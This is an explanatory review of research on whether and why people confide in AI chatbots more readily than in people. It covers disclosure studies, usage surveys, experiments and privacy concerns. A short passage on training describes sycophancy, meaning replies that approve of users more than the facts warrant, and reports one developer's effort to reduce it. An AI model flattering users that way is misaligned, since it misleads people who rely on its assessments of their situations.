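# Confiding in AI chatbots and in people: comfort, wellbeing and the evidence on companion and coaching apps

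## Disclosure, human advisers and the AI products people confide in

Self-disclosure means sharing personal information with another party. In research on people and chatbots, the term mostly covers feelings and experiences that leave the teller vulnerable, such as a fear of being left or a debt hidden from a spouse. A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Many people have begun to confide in chatbots since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The older options were to confide in a human adviser (anyone a person might turn to for help, such as a friend, relative, coach, counsellor or therapist), write in a diary, or stay silent.

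Disclosure varies in depth as well as quantity, so researchers must decide what to measure. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of companion users, used a language model to find messages in their chat histories that revealed sensitive personal experiences, excluding those that only asked the chatbot about itself. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), an experiment on gratitude writing, used a model to score each text separately for feelings, factual information and thoughts. Letters of thanks expressed deeper feelings and private reflections expressed deeper thoughts, but their overall scores did not differ, which shows that a single disclosure score can hide such differences.

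### Why disclosure matters between people

Writing about a problem can bring relief even when nobody answers. In 1986 the psychologists James Pennebaker and Sandra Beall asked students to write about an upsetting experience on four consecutive days. Those who wrote about both the facts and their feelings were in a worse mood immediately afterwards, but over the following months they made fewer visits to the health centre than students who wrote about trivial subjects. *The Words That Can't Be Shared* (2026), a small interview study of people who write messages and never send them, found that nearly all of them used the writing to make sense of a relationship. One said it helped to have "shared it with someone", even if only with themselves. Such interviews cannot show how much the writing helped, but they suggest that part of any relief after talking to a chatbot may come from the writing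 alone. A careful experiment has to separate the effect of the writing from that of the reply.

Disclosure between people also encourages disclosure in return. In their 1973 social penetration theory, Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor described how acquaintances share harmless facts first and riskier ones later, each roughly matching the other. This reciprocity protects both people, since each now knows something private about the other, and it builds closeness. When Arthur Aron and colleagues (1997) had pairs of strangers spend 45 minutes on questions that grew steadily more personal, the pairs felt closer afterwards than pairs who had made small talk.

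Human advisers differ in how much they disclose in return. A friend who hears about a divorce may talk about her own. A therapist mostly doesn't, because the session is for the client, and people still find therapy worthwhile, so a listener may be useful without confiding anything. A chatbot has no personal life to disclose, though it can produce text that reads like a disclosure. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, notes that some products express needs and vulnerabilities of their own. The exchange then seems mutual, although only the user has risked anything by confiding.

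### Four kinds of product

A general-purpose assistant is a chatbot built for many tasks, which some people also use for personal matters. ChatGPT is the most familiar example.

A companion app has a chatbot that plays a friend, partner or character, as Replika's does. According to De Freitas, companions differ from assistants by replying with empathy rather than neutrally, having no particular task to finish, and aiming at a lasting bond. The paper reports 2.5 million users for Replika, 28 million active users for Character.AI and more than 660 million users for the Chinese service XiaoIce. These counts are hard to compare because only Character.AI's refers to active users.

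A coaching app, such as the relationship coach Meeno, offers advice or practice for dealing with other people. A therapy chatbot, such as Therabot from researchers at Dartmouth College, is one that its makers have designed and tested to reduce the symptoms of a mental disorder.

These categories fit products better than conversations, because people can use the same assistant partly as a coach and partly as a diary. *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025), an analysis of Reddit posts, found people using ChatGPT to draft messages they dreaded writing, to list topics for their next therapy session, and as a journal that replies. Users also differ between products. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) compared heavy users of ChatGPT with users of Replika and found that the Replika users were more favourable towards AI in general, while the ChatGPT users were more wary.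 A result from one group may therefore not apply to the other.

### How a program produces a sympathetic reply

Most of these products now run on a large language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. The model takes in text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

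Developers first train the model to predict an enormous body of human writing, including novels, letters, advice columns and forum threads in which people console one another. In such writing, condolences are far more likely than unrelated text to follow a line such as "My father died on Tuesday". At this stage, though, the model will continue a cruel conversation as readily as a kind one.

Further training narrows the range of replies, and how soothing or frank a chatbot sounds depends heavily on what its developer chooses to reward at this stage. Developers supply examples of good replies, then have people or other models judge the model's own replies, and adjust the model to make the better-rated kind more likely. Rewarding warmth makes replies warmer, and rewarding agreement can make them sycophantic, meaning that they approve of the user more than the facts warrant. Anthropic's *How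 people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes an attempt to reduce sycophancy in conversations about relationships. The company built artificial scenarios in which users criticised the model's first assessment or supplied a lot of one-sided detail. Its model, Claude, wrote two replies to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles.

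The product's operator can also place instructions before the user's first message, for example to answer briefly or to play an affectionate boyfriend with a given name. The memory users experience is typically stored text from earlier conversations, which software adds to the model's input. Nothing in this process requires the program to feel sympathy, so its sympathetic wording is not evidence that it does.

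### How common confiding is

Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries in the summer of 2026. Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Across the countries, a median of 93% had a close friend they saw in person. In 14 of the 16 countries, Gallup used online samples that were not random, according to *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* (2026), so the percentages are a rough guide to young people in general.

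"Advice" also covers many kinds of request. Of the requests for personal guidance that Anthropic found in conversations with Claude, nearly two thirds concerned health, careers or money, and a question about a pension can reveal very little about the person asking. "Companion" is a broad term too. De Freitas cites a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which 72% had tried an AI companion at least once but only 12% had used one for emotional or mental health support. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) puts significant emotional or social use at 27% of American adults online.

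In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used an automated classifier to assign one of 24 topics to each message in a representative sample of conversations from the consumer version of ChatGPT up to July 2025. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages, compared with nearly 80% for practical guidance, information seeking and writing combined.

The two findings are compatible, because Gallup counted people who had ever confided in AI, while Chatterji and colleagues counted messages. Suppose that 100 people each send 100 messages in a month. If 33 of them each send six messages about their private lives, and all the other messages are about homework and recipes, a third of the people have confided in the chatbot, but only 198 of the 10,000 messages, or 2%, are personal. Gallup also surveyed only young people and asked about every kind of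 AI, including companion apps, whereas the ChatGPT study covered one product, a year earlier, and excluded minors. The 1.9% share still amounts to about 49 million messages a day, based on the total of 2.6 billion given by the Harvard Gazette (2025).

Other counts show how much the figure depends on how the category is defined. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* classifies the same kind of traffic by the user's purpose and puts 11% under "expressing", which includes personal reflection but also exploration and play. Anthropic found that users asked for personal guidance in about 6% of a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, and that 12% of those, or about 0.7% of all conversations, concerned relationships. Its definition required the user to ask what to do, so it excluded anyone who only wanted to talk.

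A single topic label also misses personal disclosures made as part of another request. If a man asks for help with a cover letter and mentions that he lost his last job through drinking, the label "writing" would miss the disclosure. A study of 202,590 conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, also called *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), found that this combination of a personal disclosure and a concrete request grew over three years to a fifth or more of use. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) also found self-expression rising, from a low base.

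*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) provides the best view of individuals over time. It draws on the full ChatGPT histories of 300 people, about 825,000 exchanges between December 2022 and January 2026. Over that period, more participants came to treat the chatbot as a companion, and the conversations in which they did so grew longer. By mid-2025 most participants had revealed some kind of personal data, and the kinds became more varied. The study included only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, and casual users probably disclose less.

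More Americans think chatbots hurt people who use them for emotional support than think they help. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults from June 2026. For loneliness, 39% thought chatbots do more to hurt users and 19% thought they do more to help. The figures were 36% and 17% for depression, and 29% and 22% for stress. Around three in ten were unsure in each case. Adults under 30 are more likely than older adults to use chatbots for emotional support, but 49% of them thought chatbots do more harm than good for loneliness, compared with 32% of those over 65, many of whom had no view. The question was about users in general, so the answers show what people think of the practice rather than its effects.

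### How to read the studies

Gallup found that young people who used AI as a companion were lonelier than those who did not, but warned that its data could not explain this correlation. Companion use might make people lonely, lonely people might seek out AI companions, or something else, such as a move to a new city, might lead to both. Following the same people for months helps somewhat, since it shows which change came first, but an unmeasured third factor can still cause both.

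A randomised experiment deals with the problem by letting chance decide who uses the chatbot. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average, in loneliness and in everything else, so the chatbot probably caused any later difference between them. What the result means depends on what the other group does. Comparing a chatbot with a diary tests something different from comparing it with a friend, and if every participant gets some version of the chatbot, the researchers can rank the versions but cannot tell whether any of them is better than no chatbot. De Freitas points out that two of the strongest studies on whether AI replaces human company, a four-week randomised trial and a twelve-month panel, had no group without AI.

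Many of these studies measure loneliness with the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) Loneliness Scale. Loneliness here means the gap a person feels between the social connection they have and the connection they want, so someone with a busy social life can still score high. The standard version has 20 items, such as how often the person lacks companionship, each scored from 1 to 4. Totals range from 20 to 80, and higher totals mean greater loneliness. Shorter versions have eight or three items, so a two-point drop can be trivial on the 20-item version but large on the three-item one.

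Researchers get round this with a standardised effect size, usually Cohen's *d*: the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals' scores spread around the average. Say that after a month the chatbot group averages 42 on the 20-item scale, the comparison group averages 45, and the standard deviation is 10. Then

*d* = (45 − 42) / 10 = 0.3.

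By a common convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.3 means that about 62% of the chatbot group are less lonely than the average member of the comparison group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. A difference of this size can matter across millions of users but be hard to notice in any one of them. The usual measure of correlation is *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes along with the other, so an *r* of 0.2 accounts for 4% of the variation.

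A *p*-value measures how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when *p* is below 0.05. *Supporting Without Taking Over* compared two kinds of AI writing help and reported a *p* of 0.752 for overall disclosure, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about three times in four. This gives no reason to think that the kind of help mattered, but it does not prove that it made no difference, because a small trial can easily miss a modest effect.

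## Whether people tell an AI more than they tell a person

The idea that people will tell a machine things they would hide from a person is older than chatbots. In 1996 Suzanne Weisband and Sara Kiesler pooled studies comparing computerised questionnaires with paper forms and interviews, and found that people disclosed more to the computer, especially about illegal or stigmatised behaviour. But those programs only asked questions and stored the answers. Experiments with conversational programs have given mixed results, partly because researchers have measured different things and compared the programs with different kinds of human.

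### Willingness, amount and intimacy

Willingness to disclose is what people say they would share, or how comfortable they expect to feel sharing it. Survey questions about whether a chatbot is easier to talk to measure something close to this. The amount disclosed is a count, usually of words or separate personal facts. Intimacy is how private or exposing the content is. People can be willing to disclose and write a lot without sharing what is most private. For example, a woman may be willing to discuss her marriage and write 500 words about who does the housework, but not mention that she is having an affair.

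Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Small Talk*, grade messages by depth, from small talk that reveals nothing, through public facts, preferences and matters of personal meaning, to emotional vulnerability. They illustrate the levels with messages from a language model playing an invented product designer. In a message near the shallow end, the designer mentions looking at sketches for a new device. In one at the deep end, the designer writes "my chest gets so tight before i hit send" and describes feeling like a fraud. The messages are 30 and 31 words long, so a word count would barely distinguish them. A second model grades each message by checking it for information, thoughts and feelings, and assigns the deepest level only if at least two of these are deeply personal.

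People's reports of how much they disclose are not a safe substitute for reading their messages. *Tailored to you* (2026), an experiment on personalised chatbots, found no difference between versions on a self-disclosure questionnaire, but participants may have shared more separate pieces of personal information with the version that remembered earlier conversations.

People can also disclose more than they would like on reflection. *Disclose with Care* (2026) had a chatbot interview 188 people on a sensitive topic and let some of them revise the transcript afterwards. Those who edited with an AI's help left less identifying information in it. The paper describes oversharing as common in such interviews, but every participant had a chatbot interviewer, so the experiment cannot show that they would have told a person less. *The Rise of AI Companions* linked more disclosure to lower wellbeing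 among companion users.

### The believed partner and the real partner

Comparing a chatbot with a person changes both whom users think they are talking to and who or what writes the replies. The belief could affect how much users disclose because a person can disapprove or gossip, and the replies could affect it because programs and people write differently. Researchers can vary the two separately by deceiving some participants about their partner, which gives four combinations.

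| | A program composes the replies | A person composes the replies |
|---|---|---|
| **The user believes it is a program** | Ordinary chatbot use | A hidden person poses as a chatbot |
| **The user believes it is a person** | A chatbot poses as a person | Ordinary online chat between people |

Comparing the two rows within a column isolates the effect of belief, because the replies come from the same kind of source, and comparing the two columns within a row isolates the effect of the replies. In everyday life people choose between ordinary chatbot use and ordinary human conversation, which sit in opposite corners of the table. An experiment comparing only those corners can show which one people disclose more to, but not whether belief or the replies made the difference.

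In the Wizard of Oz method, a hidden person operates what participants take to be a machine. An experiment that covers all four combinations of label (AI or person) and actual replier (AI or person) can also test whether the effect of the label depends on who is really replying, which is called an interaction.

### Early experiments: less fear, similar disclosure

Much of the case for confiding in machines rests on an experiment at the University of Southern California. *It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) describes spoken health interviews between an animated woman on a screen and adults recruited through the classified-ads site Craigslist. The virtual interviewer began with easy questions, moved on to symptoms such as poor sleep, and ended with happier subjects. It could nod, smile, ask follow-up questions and offer sympathy.

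The experimenters told some participants that a computer program ran the interviewer. They told the others that a colleague in another room would watch, listen and choose its lines. In each group, a program actually ran some of the interviews and a hidden person ran the rest, so the experiment tested all four combinations.

In questionnaires after the interview, participants who believed a program ran the interviewer averaged 16.5 on a scale of fear of negative evaluation, compared with 18.6 for those who believed a human ran it. They also scored lower on impression management, the tendency to present oneself in a flattering light (56.3 compared with 59.8). Whether a program or a human actually ran the interviewer made no difference to either score. One participant who thought people were watching said, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

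These results are weaker evidence about disclosure than they first appear. The questionnaires measured obstacles to disclosure, and Gratch and colleagues acknowledged that they had no objective measure of what people revealed. They excluded at least 85 of the 239 people recruited, mostly for answering incorrectly when asked who had controlled the interviewer. Excluding people for what they believed can undo the balance that random assignment creates. The effect on fear was also probably smaller than the paper's *d* of 0.75, because the paper's test statistic implies a *d* of about 0.4. The human alternative was an unseen stranger watching through a camera, which is very different from confiding in a friend.

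Lucas, Gratch and colleagues' (2014) journal paper on the same research came closer to measuring behaviour. Participants who believed they were talking to a program showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose. Hatmaker's press article, *Study shows you're more honest with a virtual doctor*, made the stronger claim that people are "far more likely to confide intimate details" to a virtual human, but the observers' ratings of willingness did not measure how many intimate details people shared.

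The team later tried virtual interviewers with military personnel, who often hide psychological symptoms for fear of harming their careers. *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017) found that service members just back from Afghanistan reported more symptoms to the virtual interviewer than on either the official health form or an anonymous version of it. In a second, larger sample, the difference fell just short of statistical significance. This suggests that a responsive interviewer can draw out more symptoms than a questionnaire, but there was no human interviewer for comparison.

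Annabell Ho, Jeffrey Hancock and Adam Miner (2018) tested whether believing a chat partner is a chatbot changes how people respond. They asked some participants to talk about their feelings on a problem and others to talk about their schedule for the day. A person wrote every reply, but half of each group thought they were chatting with a chatbot. Ho reports in *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health* (Public Health Post) that people who discussed their feelings felt better and more understood than people who discussed their schedules, and that they benefited equally whether they thought they were chatting with a person or a chatbot. They also disclosed just as much to the supposed chatbot as to the supposed person.

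The team used hidden people because the chatbots of the time could not respond well to an emotional disclosure. The experiment therefore shows how people react to the idea of a chatbot when its replies are as good as a person's. It was also small. *Replika in the Metaverse*, a paper on the ethics of artificial empathy, reports 98 participants. With about 49 people under each label, the margin of error on a difference between the labels is roughly plus or minus 0.4 standard deviations, so the team could easily have missed an effect as large as the one on fear in the 2014 experiment.

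A further experiment, in Ho's doctoral thesis *Understanding the impact of conversational AI on supportive interactions* (2018), did find a difference. It varied whether the partner was labelled a chatbot or a person, and whether the partner validated or dismissed what the participant said. Participants' immediate reactions depended only on the kind of response, but how they disclosed and how they felt later also depended on whether they believed the partner was a chatbot. People may therefore disclose equally to chatbots and humans only when the partner is kind.

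In *Digital Confessions*, Croes and colleagues (2024) assigned 286 people to a human or a chatbot, each with high or low empathy, and had them rate how intimate their own disclosures were. The ratings did not differ between human and chatbot. Participants feared judgement less with the chatbot but trusted the human more. Their sense of anonymity was the only factor that directly affected intimacy.

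The 2014 experiment seemed to link feeling less judged with disclosing more. Here, people again felt less judged by a machine, but they did not say anything more intimate to it. Lower trust may have cancelled the benefit of lower fear. Fear of judgement may also matter less than people suppose once a conversation is anonymous, as it was for both kinds of partner in many of these experiments.

### Newer experiments: the human label draws longer answers

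Gabriella Warren-Smith, Guy Laban and colleagues (2025) had the same scripted chatbot interview each of 22 adults twice, once as "Chatbot D12" and once as "Sam", a human research assistant. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) reports that participants wrote longer answers to Sam, felt they had disclosed more and found the conversation more comforting. However, they expressed stronger positive and negative emotions in their answers to D12. Whether people appear to open up more to a human may therefore depend on whether researchers measure the length of answers or their emotional language.

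Most participants suspected that Sam was a chatbot too, so the label seems to have affected their answers even though it did not convince most of them. They may have given a named research assistant fuller answers out of politeness. The questions were about health, work, social life and personal goals, which people can discuss without confessing much, and 22 people are too few to settle the matter even though each one talked to both versions.

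A much larger German experiment, reported in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), had a similar result for length. The participants were 492 university students with no current mental health problems. Each exchanged written answers with an unseen partner, using a shortened version of the increasingly personal questions that Arthur Aron's team had given to strangers. The researchers had prepared the partners' answers in advance. Some came from six real students, and the rest came from PaLM 2, a Google language model that generated six fictional students and their answers.

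In the first part of the research, every participant believed their partner was human. After the personal questions, those who read the AI's answers felt closer to their partner than those who read the real students' answers, averaging 4.48 compared with 3.85 on a nine-point scale. After small talk, the two groups did not differ significantly.

Participants also disclosed slightly more to the AI. The researchers measured disclosure with software that calculates the share of words about oneself, emotions and social life. Participants scored 34.8 with the AI and 33.3 with the real students, a difference that barely reached significance (*p* = 0.049), and their answers were equally long. A likely reason is reciprocity, since participants tended to disclose more when their partners did, and the fictional students' answers scored higher than the real students' answers, at 38.0 compared with 32.3.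 The link between partners' and participants' disclosure was weak (*r* = 0.18, or about 3% of the variation), but it suggests that a program can get people to disclose a little more by appearing to confide in them.

The second part added participants who believed they were reading an AI's answers, though some were reading a student's. Kleinert and colleagues found that the AI label lowered closeness from 4.17 to 3.72 and shortened participants' answers by about 8%, from an average of 198 words to 182. The density of disclosure was almost unchanged, at 34.1 under both labels, so by this measure people's answers were just as personal when they thought they were writing to a machine.

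The experiment does not fully establish the claim in the paper's full title that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human". That claim requires the AI's answers to have a significantly larger advantage under the human label than under the AI label, and the test for that interaction was not significant (*p* = 0.155). It is safer to conclude that the AI's answers produced more closeness than human ones when participants thought a person had written them, and that the AI label reduced closeness whoever had written the answers.

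Interviews with 15 people after a conversation with an AI interviewer, reported in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), may help explain why people might feel freer with a machine but write less to it. Five felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody seemed to be observing or evaluating them. Some participants, however, gave shallower answers because they felt no duty to keep a listener engaged. Without a human listener, people may feel less need to hold back or to make an effort, and which effect is stronger could vary between conversations.

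The best evidence that people write more to an AI comes from conversations with recent models. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked participants to recall a significant emotional experience from the past month, then randomly assigned them to discuss it by text for five minutes with an AI or another participant. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the next. Everyone knew which kind of partner they had. Across the 944 people in the final analysis, those talking to the AI wrote an average of 28.7 words per turn, compared with 21.0 for those talking to a person, over a similar number of exchanges.

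Shi and colleagues reported these word counts only to describe the conversations and did not test the difference. Because the experiment compared ordinary chatbot use with ordinary human chat, it cannot separate the effect of believing the listener is an AI from the effect of the replies. The replies are an obvious possible explanation, since the AI wrote about 57 words per turn and the human listeners about 15, and people may match a long, attentive message with a longer one of their own. The longer messages were also not necessarily more intimate.

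### What may explain the conflict

Taken together, the experiments give some evidence that people can feel less exposed to judgement when they believe no person is listening. Whether they then disclose more seems to depend on several features of the situation, and the experiments do not support the general claim that people open up more to machines.

Whether people tell an AI more than they tell a person probably depends most on who the person is. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, between 63% and 76% of participants said they would rather discuss their experience with an AI than with another participant, who was a stranger. The same paper includes a month-long study that asked 981 people using ChatGPT whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, without limiting "human" to strangers. At the start, 82% chose a human and 25% chose a chatbot, and people could choose both.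 The two samples and questions differ in other ways, but the reversal suggests that people's preference for an AI over a stranger is weak evidence that they would prefer one to a sister or a therapist. None of the experiments described here randomly assigned people to confide in either a chatbot or someone they were close to.

How much people tell an AI also depends on the stakes. In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026) asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" Depending on the group, the question came from a doctor in the room, a doctor on a text chat or a chatbot. Average willingness to disclose was 4.78 with the doctor in the room, 4.23 with the doctor on the text chat and 3.85 with the chatbot. People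 did not feel less restrained with the chatbot than with either doctor.

Only part of that result bears on the difference between people and machines. The chatbot differed significantly from the doctor in the room (*d* = 0.59), but not from the doctor on the chat. Many participants in the doctor-chat group also seem to have doubted that the doctor was human. Their average agreement that they had chatted with a machine was 5.1 on a seven-point scale, close to the chatbot group's 5.9. All participants were predicting what they would do in an imagined situation. Alsaad and colleagues suggest that people distrust medical AI because it lacks accountability, although they did not measure trust. This explanation is plausible for questions that could lead to a diagnosis, but someone who wants to complain about a flatmate has less need of an accountable listener.

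It is easy to confuse how embarrassing a disclosure is with how serious its consequences could be. An odd sexual fantasy can be very embarrassing to reveal but have few practical consequences, while a mildly embarrassing symptom might lead to a pilot losing their licence. A machine's apparent lack of judgement should help most with embarrassment. Worries about records and consequences could be just as strong with a machine, or stronger, if the user suspects that someone will read the conversation later. The experiments were not designed to separate these two concerns, so this remains a hypothesis.

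The quality of the replies has also changed a great deal. The 2014 interviewer chose from a library of prepared lines. Ho, Hancock and Miner avoided the problem by having people give the replies, Warren-Smith and colleagues used a script, and the partners' answers in the German experiment could not respond to anything the participant had written. Only the experiments by Shi and colleagues let people converse freely with recent models. When an older experiment found no difference, that result may still hold for the effect of labelling the partner a person or an AI, but it is weak evidence of how much people disclose in response to a modern chatbot's questions and sympathy.

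Most of the experiments covered a first meeting. *Replika in the Metaverse* describes a study of 18 Replika users whose conversations began superficially and became more emotional as their trust grew. *Bowling with ChatGPT* found that people revealed more varied kinds of personal data over time. People also reveal more to one another as they get to know each other, so these changes do not show that long-term users tell a chatbot more than they would tell a friend.

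A chatbot's replies may change as a conversation deepens. Kwok and colleagues varied what the user had disclosed earlier, kept the depth of the latest message the same, and compared how several language models responded. Earlier disclosures changed the replies, particularly whether the model accepted or challenged the user's point of view, and the change tended to last for several turns after the user returned to shallow topics. A chatbot may therefore respond quite differently to someone who has confided in it for months than to a study volunteer who uses it for five minutes.

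## Why confiding in an AI can feel easier

People can find it easier to confide in a chatbot than in a person without telling it any more. They feel comfort, which here means expecting little harm to come from a disclosure. Someone may chat to a hairdresser about a bad date because nothing much seems likely to come of it. Trust is the belief that a listener is competent, well-meaning and discreet, and it can exist without comfort. A man may trust his doctor completely and still dread telling her how much he drinks. Safety depends on what happens to the information afterwards, whatever the speaker expected. People can even feel more comfortable with one listener but trust another more, as in Croes and colleagues' experiment, where participants feared judgement less from the chatbot but trusted the human more.

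### The argument from low social cost

The usual explanation of this comfort has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People keep things to themselves because they expect disclosure to bring judgement, burden the listener or have consequences they cannot control.
2. They expect less of all this when the listener is an AI.
3. The benefits they expect from talking do not fall by as much as the costs.
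4. They therefore feel freer to talk to an AI.

The conclusion depends on the third premise, which is easy to overlook. A locked diary has fewer social drawbacks than any chatbot, yet many people would still rather talk to a friend.

### Why people hold back

Some of the best evidence on the first premise comes from Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions*, a survey with the same title as the study of chat histories described earlier. The survey, conducted in May 2026, covered 1,000 American "AI companion users", a broader group than the label suggests. It included adults who used a language model at least occasionally and had used one in the past six months for entertainment, sharing thoughts and experiences, advice on personal matters, company when lonely, discussing feelings, role-playing situations or romantic chat. People who meet this definition make up the 27% of online adults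 mentioned earlier. Two thirds of them had used AI for entertainment, but only 32% had used it to discuss their feelings, so some may have used it only for entertainment.

In the Elon survey, 39% of these users said they tell AI things they would not tell other people. The share was 47% among people with no more than two close relationships and 32% among those with six or more. The 39% equals about 11% of all adults online, which is close to the 13% of US adults who had told a chatbot a secret or problem they had told no human, according to a YouGov poll reported in The Next Web's *AI chatbots are quietly becoming the uninvited third person in people's relationships* (2026).

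Elon invited the 39% to describe what they told AI, and the selection of answers it published includes all three worries. Many respondents mentioned judgement, including one who confides "things I would fear other people's judgment about". Some didn't want to burden others. One cries to the chatbot "instead of bothering my husband and my friends and family", and another wrote, "I put on a fake smile so my friends and family don't worry." A respondent with bipolar disorder hid suicidal thoughts from a therapist for fear of the consequences, explaining, "I don't want him to force me into inpatient therapy".

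Other patients who hide suicidal thoughts often have the same fear. Matt Blanchard and Barry Farber (2020) asked 66 therapy patients why they had concealed such thoughts from their therapist. Seventy per cent said they feared practical consequences, above all involuntary hospital treatment.

The Elon answers come from people who chose to reply, so we cannot tell from them how common each motive is. Some of the secrets were trivial, such as recipes for "things I pretend to be good at making". One respondent answered, "Um, if I don't tell other people why would I tell it to you?", and the most guarded people probably did not reply at all.

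The first premise still seems to describe accurately what people expect, but their expectations are often too gloomy. In a series of experiments, Michael Kardas, Amit Kumar and Nicholas Epley found that people overestimated how harshly others would judge them for revealing something negative about themselves. Xuan Zhao and Epley (2022) found that people who needed help underestimated how willing others were to give it. Confiding in an AI may therefore feel easier partly because people fear others' reactions more than they need to, and someone who avoids confiding in people has little chance to learn this.

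### How far an AI removes the costs

Most AI companion users do not feel judged. In the Elon survey, 58% said they never feel judged after using AI, 25% said rarely and 16% said sometimes or often. Yet 42% agreed that AI makes moral judgements, while 28% disagreed. Some people apparently think a chatbot can judge conduct but do not feel judged by it, probably because its judgement has no social consequences. Even so, 24% felt pressure to respond to AI in certain ways, and people can still feel ashamed when they read what they have confessed.

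The strongest argument for confiding in an AI is that it doesn't burden anyone. A program has no worries of its own, so a user can go over the same break-up every night for a month without wearing anyone out. But people often like to be asked for help, and a friendship where nobody asks for it is not obviously better. One of Elon's respondents observed that "giving to others is a very important element in real relationships".

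A chatbot may remove some of the benefits of confiding along with the drawbacks. A friend can bring round a meal, remember the conversation a year later and confide something in return. When Elon University asked whether people would rather have a conversation with AI or with friends and family, 59% chose friends and family, 11% chose AI and 27% valued both similarly. The question was about conversation in general, so the answers might differ for an embarrassing secret.

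The psychologist Ashleigh Golden, quoted by The Next Web, compares confiding in a chatbot to the safety of telling a stranger, with the added feeling of being deeply understood. Neither a chatbot nor a stranger is likely to tell the speaker's friends, but the comparison works badly for records. A stranger on a train may never learn the speaker's name and will forget most of the story, whereas a chatbot company may hold an account with an email address and a word-for-word transcript.

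In August 2025 OpenAI said that its staff review conversations in which a user appears to be planning to hurt someone else, and that they may alert the police. It said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police at the time, to respect users' privacy. Someone who confides in ChatGPT to avoid human intervention is therefore relying on a company policy that could change.

### Friends, parents, professionals and chatbots

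Whether a chatbot feels easier to confide in also depends on who else the person could talk to. In January 2026 the pollster Ipsos BVA surveyed 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland for the CNIL, France's data protection authority, and the health insurer Groupe VYV. *L'impact des usages de l'IA sur la santé mentale des jeunes européens* (2026) gives the percentage who found it very or fairly easy to talk about their problems with each kind of listener. The anxiety columns use the GAD-7, a seven-question screening test. A score of 10 or more suggests a possible anxiety disorder.

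| Easy to talk to | All French respondents | French, GAD-7 below 10 | French, GAD-7 of 10 or more | French, now seeing a psychologist or psychiatrist | Range across the other three countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends | 68% | 74% | 55% | 74% | 63–65% |
| Parents | 61% | 71% | 36% | 53% | 55–61% |
| AI tools | 51% | 49% | 58% | 62% | 56–57% |
| A health professional, such as a GP | 49% | 54% | 38% | 68% | 43–50% |
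| A psychologist | 37% | 35% | 42% | 74% | 32–38% |

The figures in the first column cover only the 1,000 French respondents, although some reports, including Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* (2026), present them as the result for all four countries. In France, AI came behind friends and parents, about level with health professionals and well ahead of psychologists. It did better elsewhere, and in one country it beat parents by 57% to 55%.

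The figure for psychologists is low partly because Ipsos BVA asked everyone, including people who had never met a psychologist. Among those currently seeing a psychologist or psychiatrist, 74% found psychologists easy to talk to, compared with 62% for AI. People who find therapy hard may drop out, which would raise the 74% figure. Even so, much of the chatbot's lead over psychologists may come from people guessing what talking to a psychologist would be like.

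AI ranked first among the most anxious French respondents, but its three-point lead over friends means little in a group of about 280. Only 36% of this group found their parents easy to talk to, compared with 71% of the other respondents, while the share who found AI easy to talk to was just nine points higher than among the others. Between 49% and 53% of every age group found AI easy to talk to, but the figure for parents was 85% among those aged 11 and 12 and 38% among those aged 21 and 22. AI rises in the ranking mainly because people seem harder to talk to.

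Ipsos BVA also asked the 475 French respondents who had used AI for personal or intimate problems to pick their reasons from a list. The most common reasons were that AI is always available (51%), that it is easier than talking to a real person (40%), that it is entertaining (38%), that it lets them feel heard without judgement (36%) and that they can discuss things they tell nobody else (35%). Anxious users were more likely than the others to choose the lack of judgement (41% compared with 32%) and the cost of seeing a psychologist (27% compared with 14%).

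The list had no option about burdening people or about consequences, so it can't be used to rank those motives. It does show that the social drawbacks of confiding in people are only part of the explanation, because availability and price matter too. A student awake at three in the morning may turn to a chatbot simply because everyone else is asleep.

### Comfort without trust in privacy

In the Elon survey, 58% of companion users agreed that they feel comfortable sharing their true thoughts and feelings with AI, and 19% disagreed. Only 31% trusted "completely" or "quite a lot" that their conversations are private and confidential, while 39% trusted this a little or not at all. So at least 27% of users (58 minus 31) were comfortable sharing without high trust in privacy.

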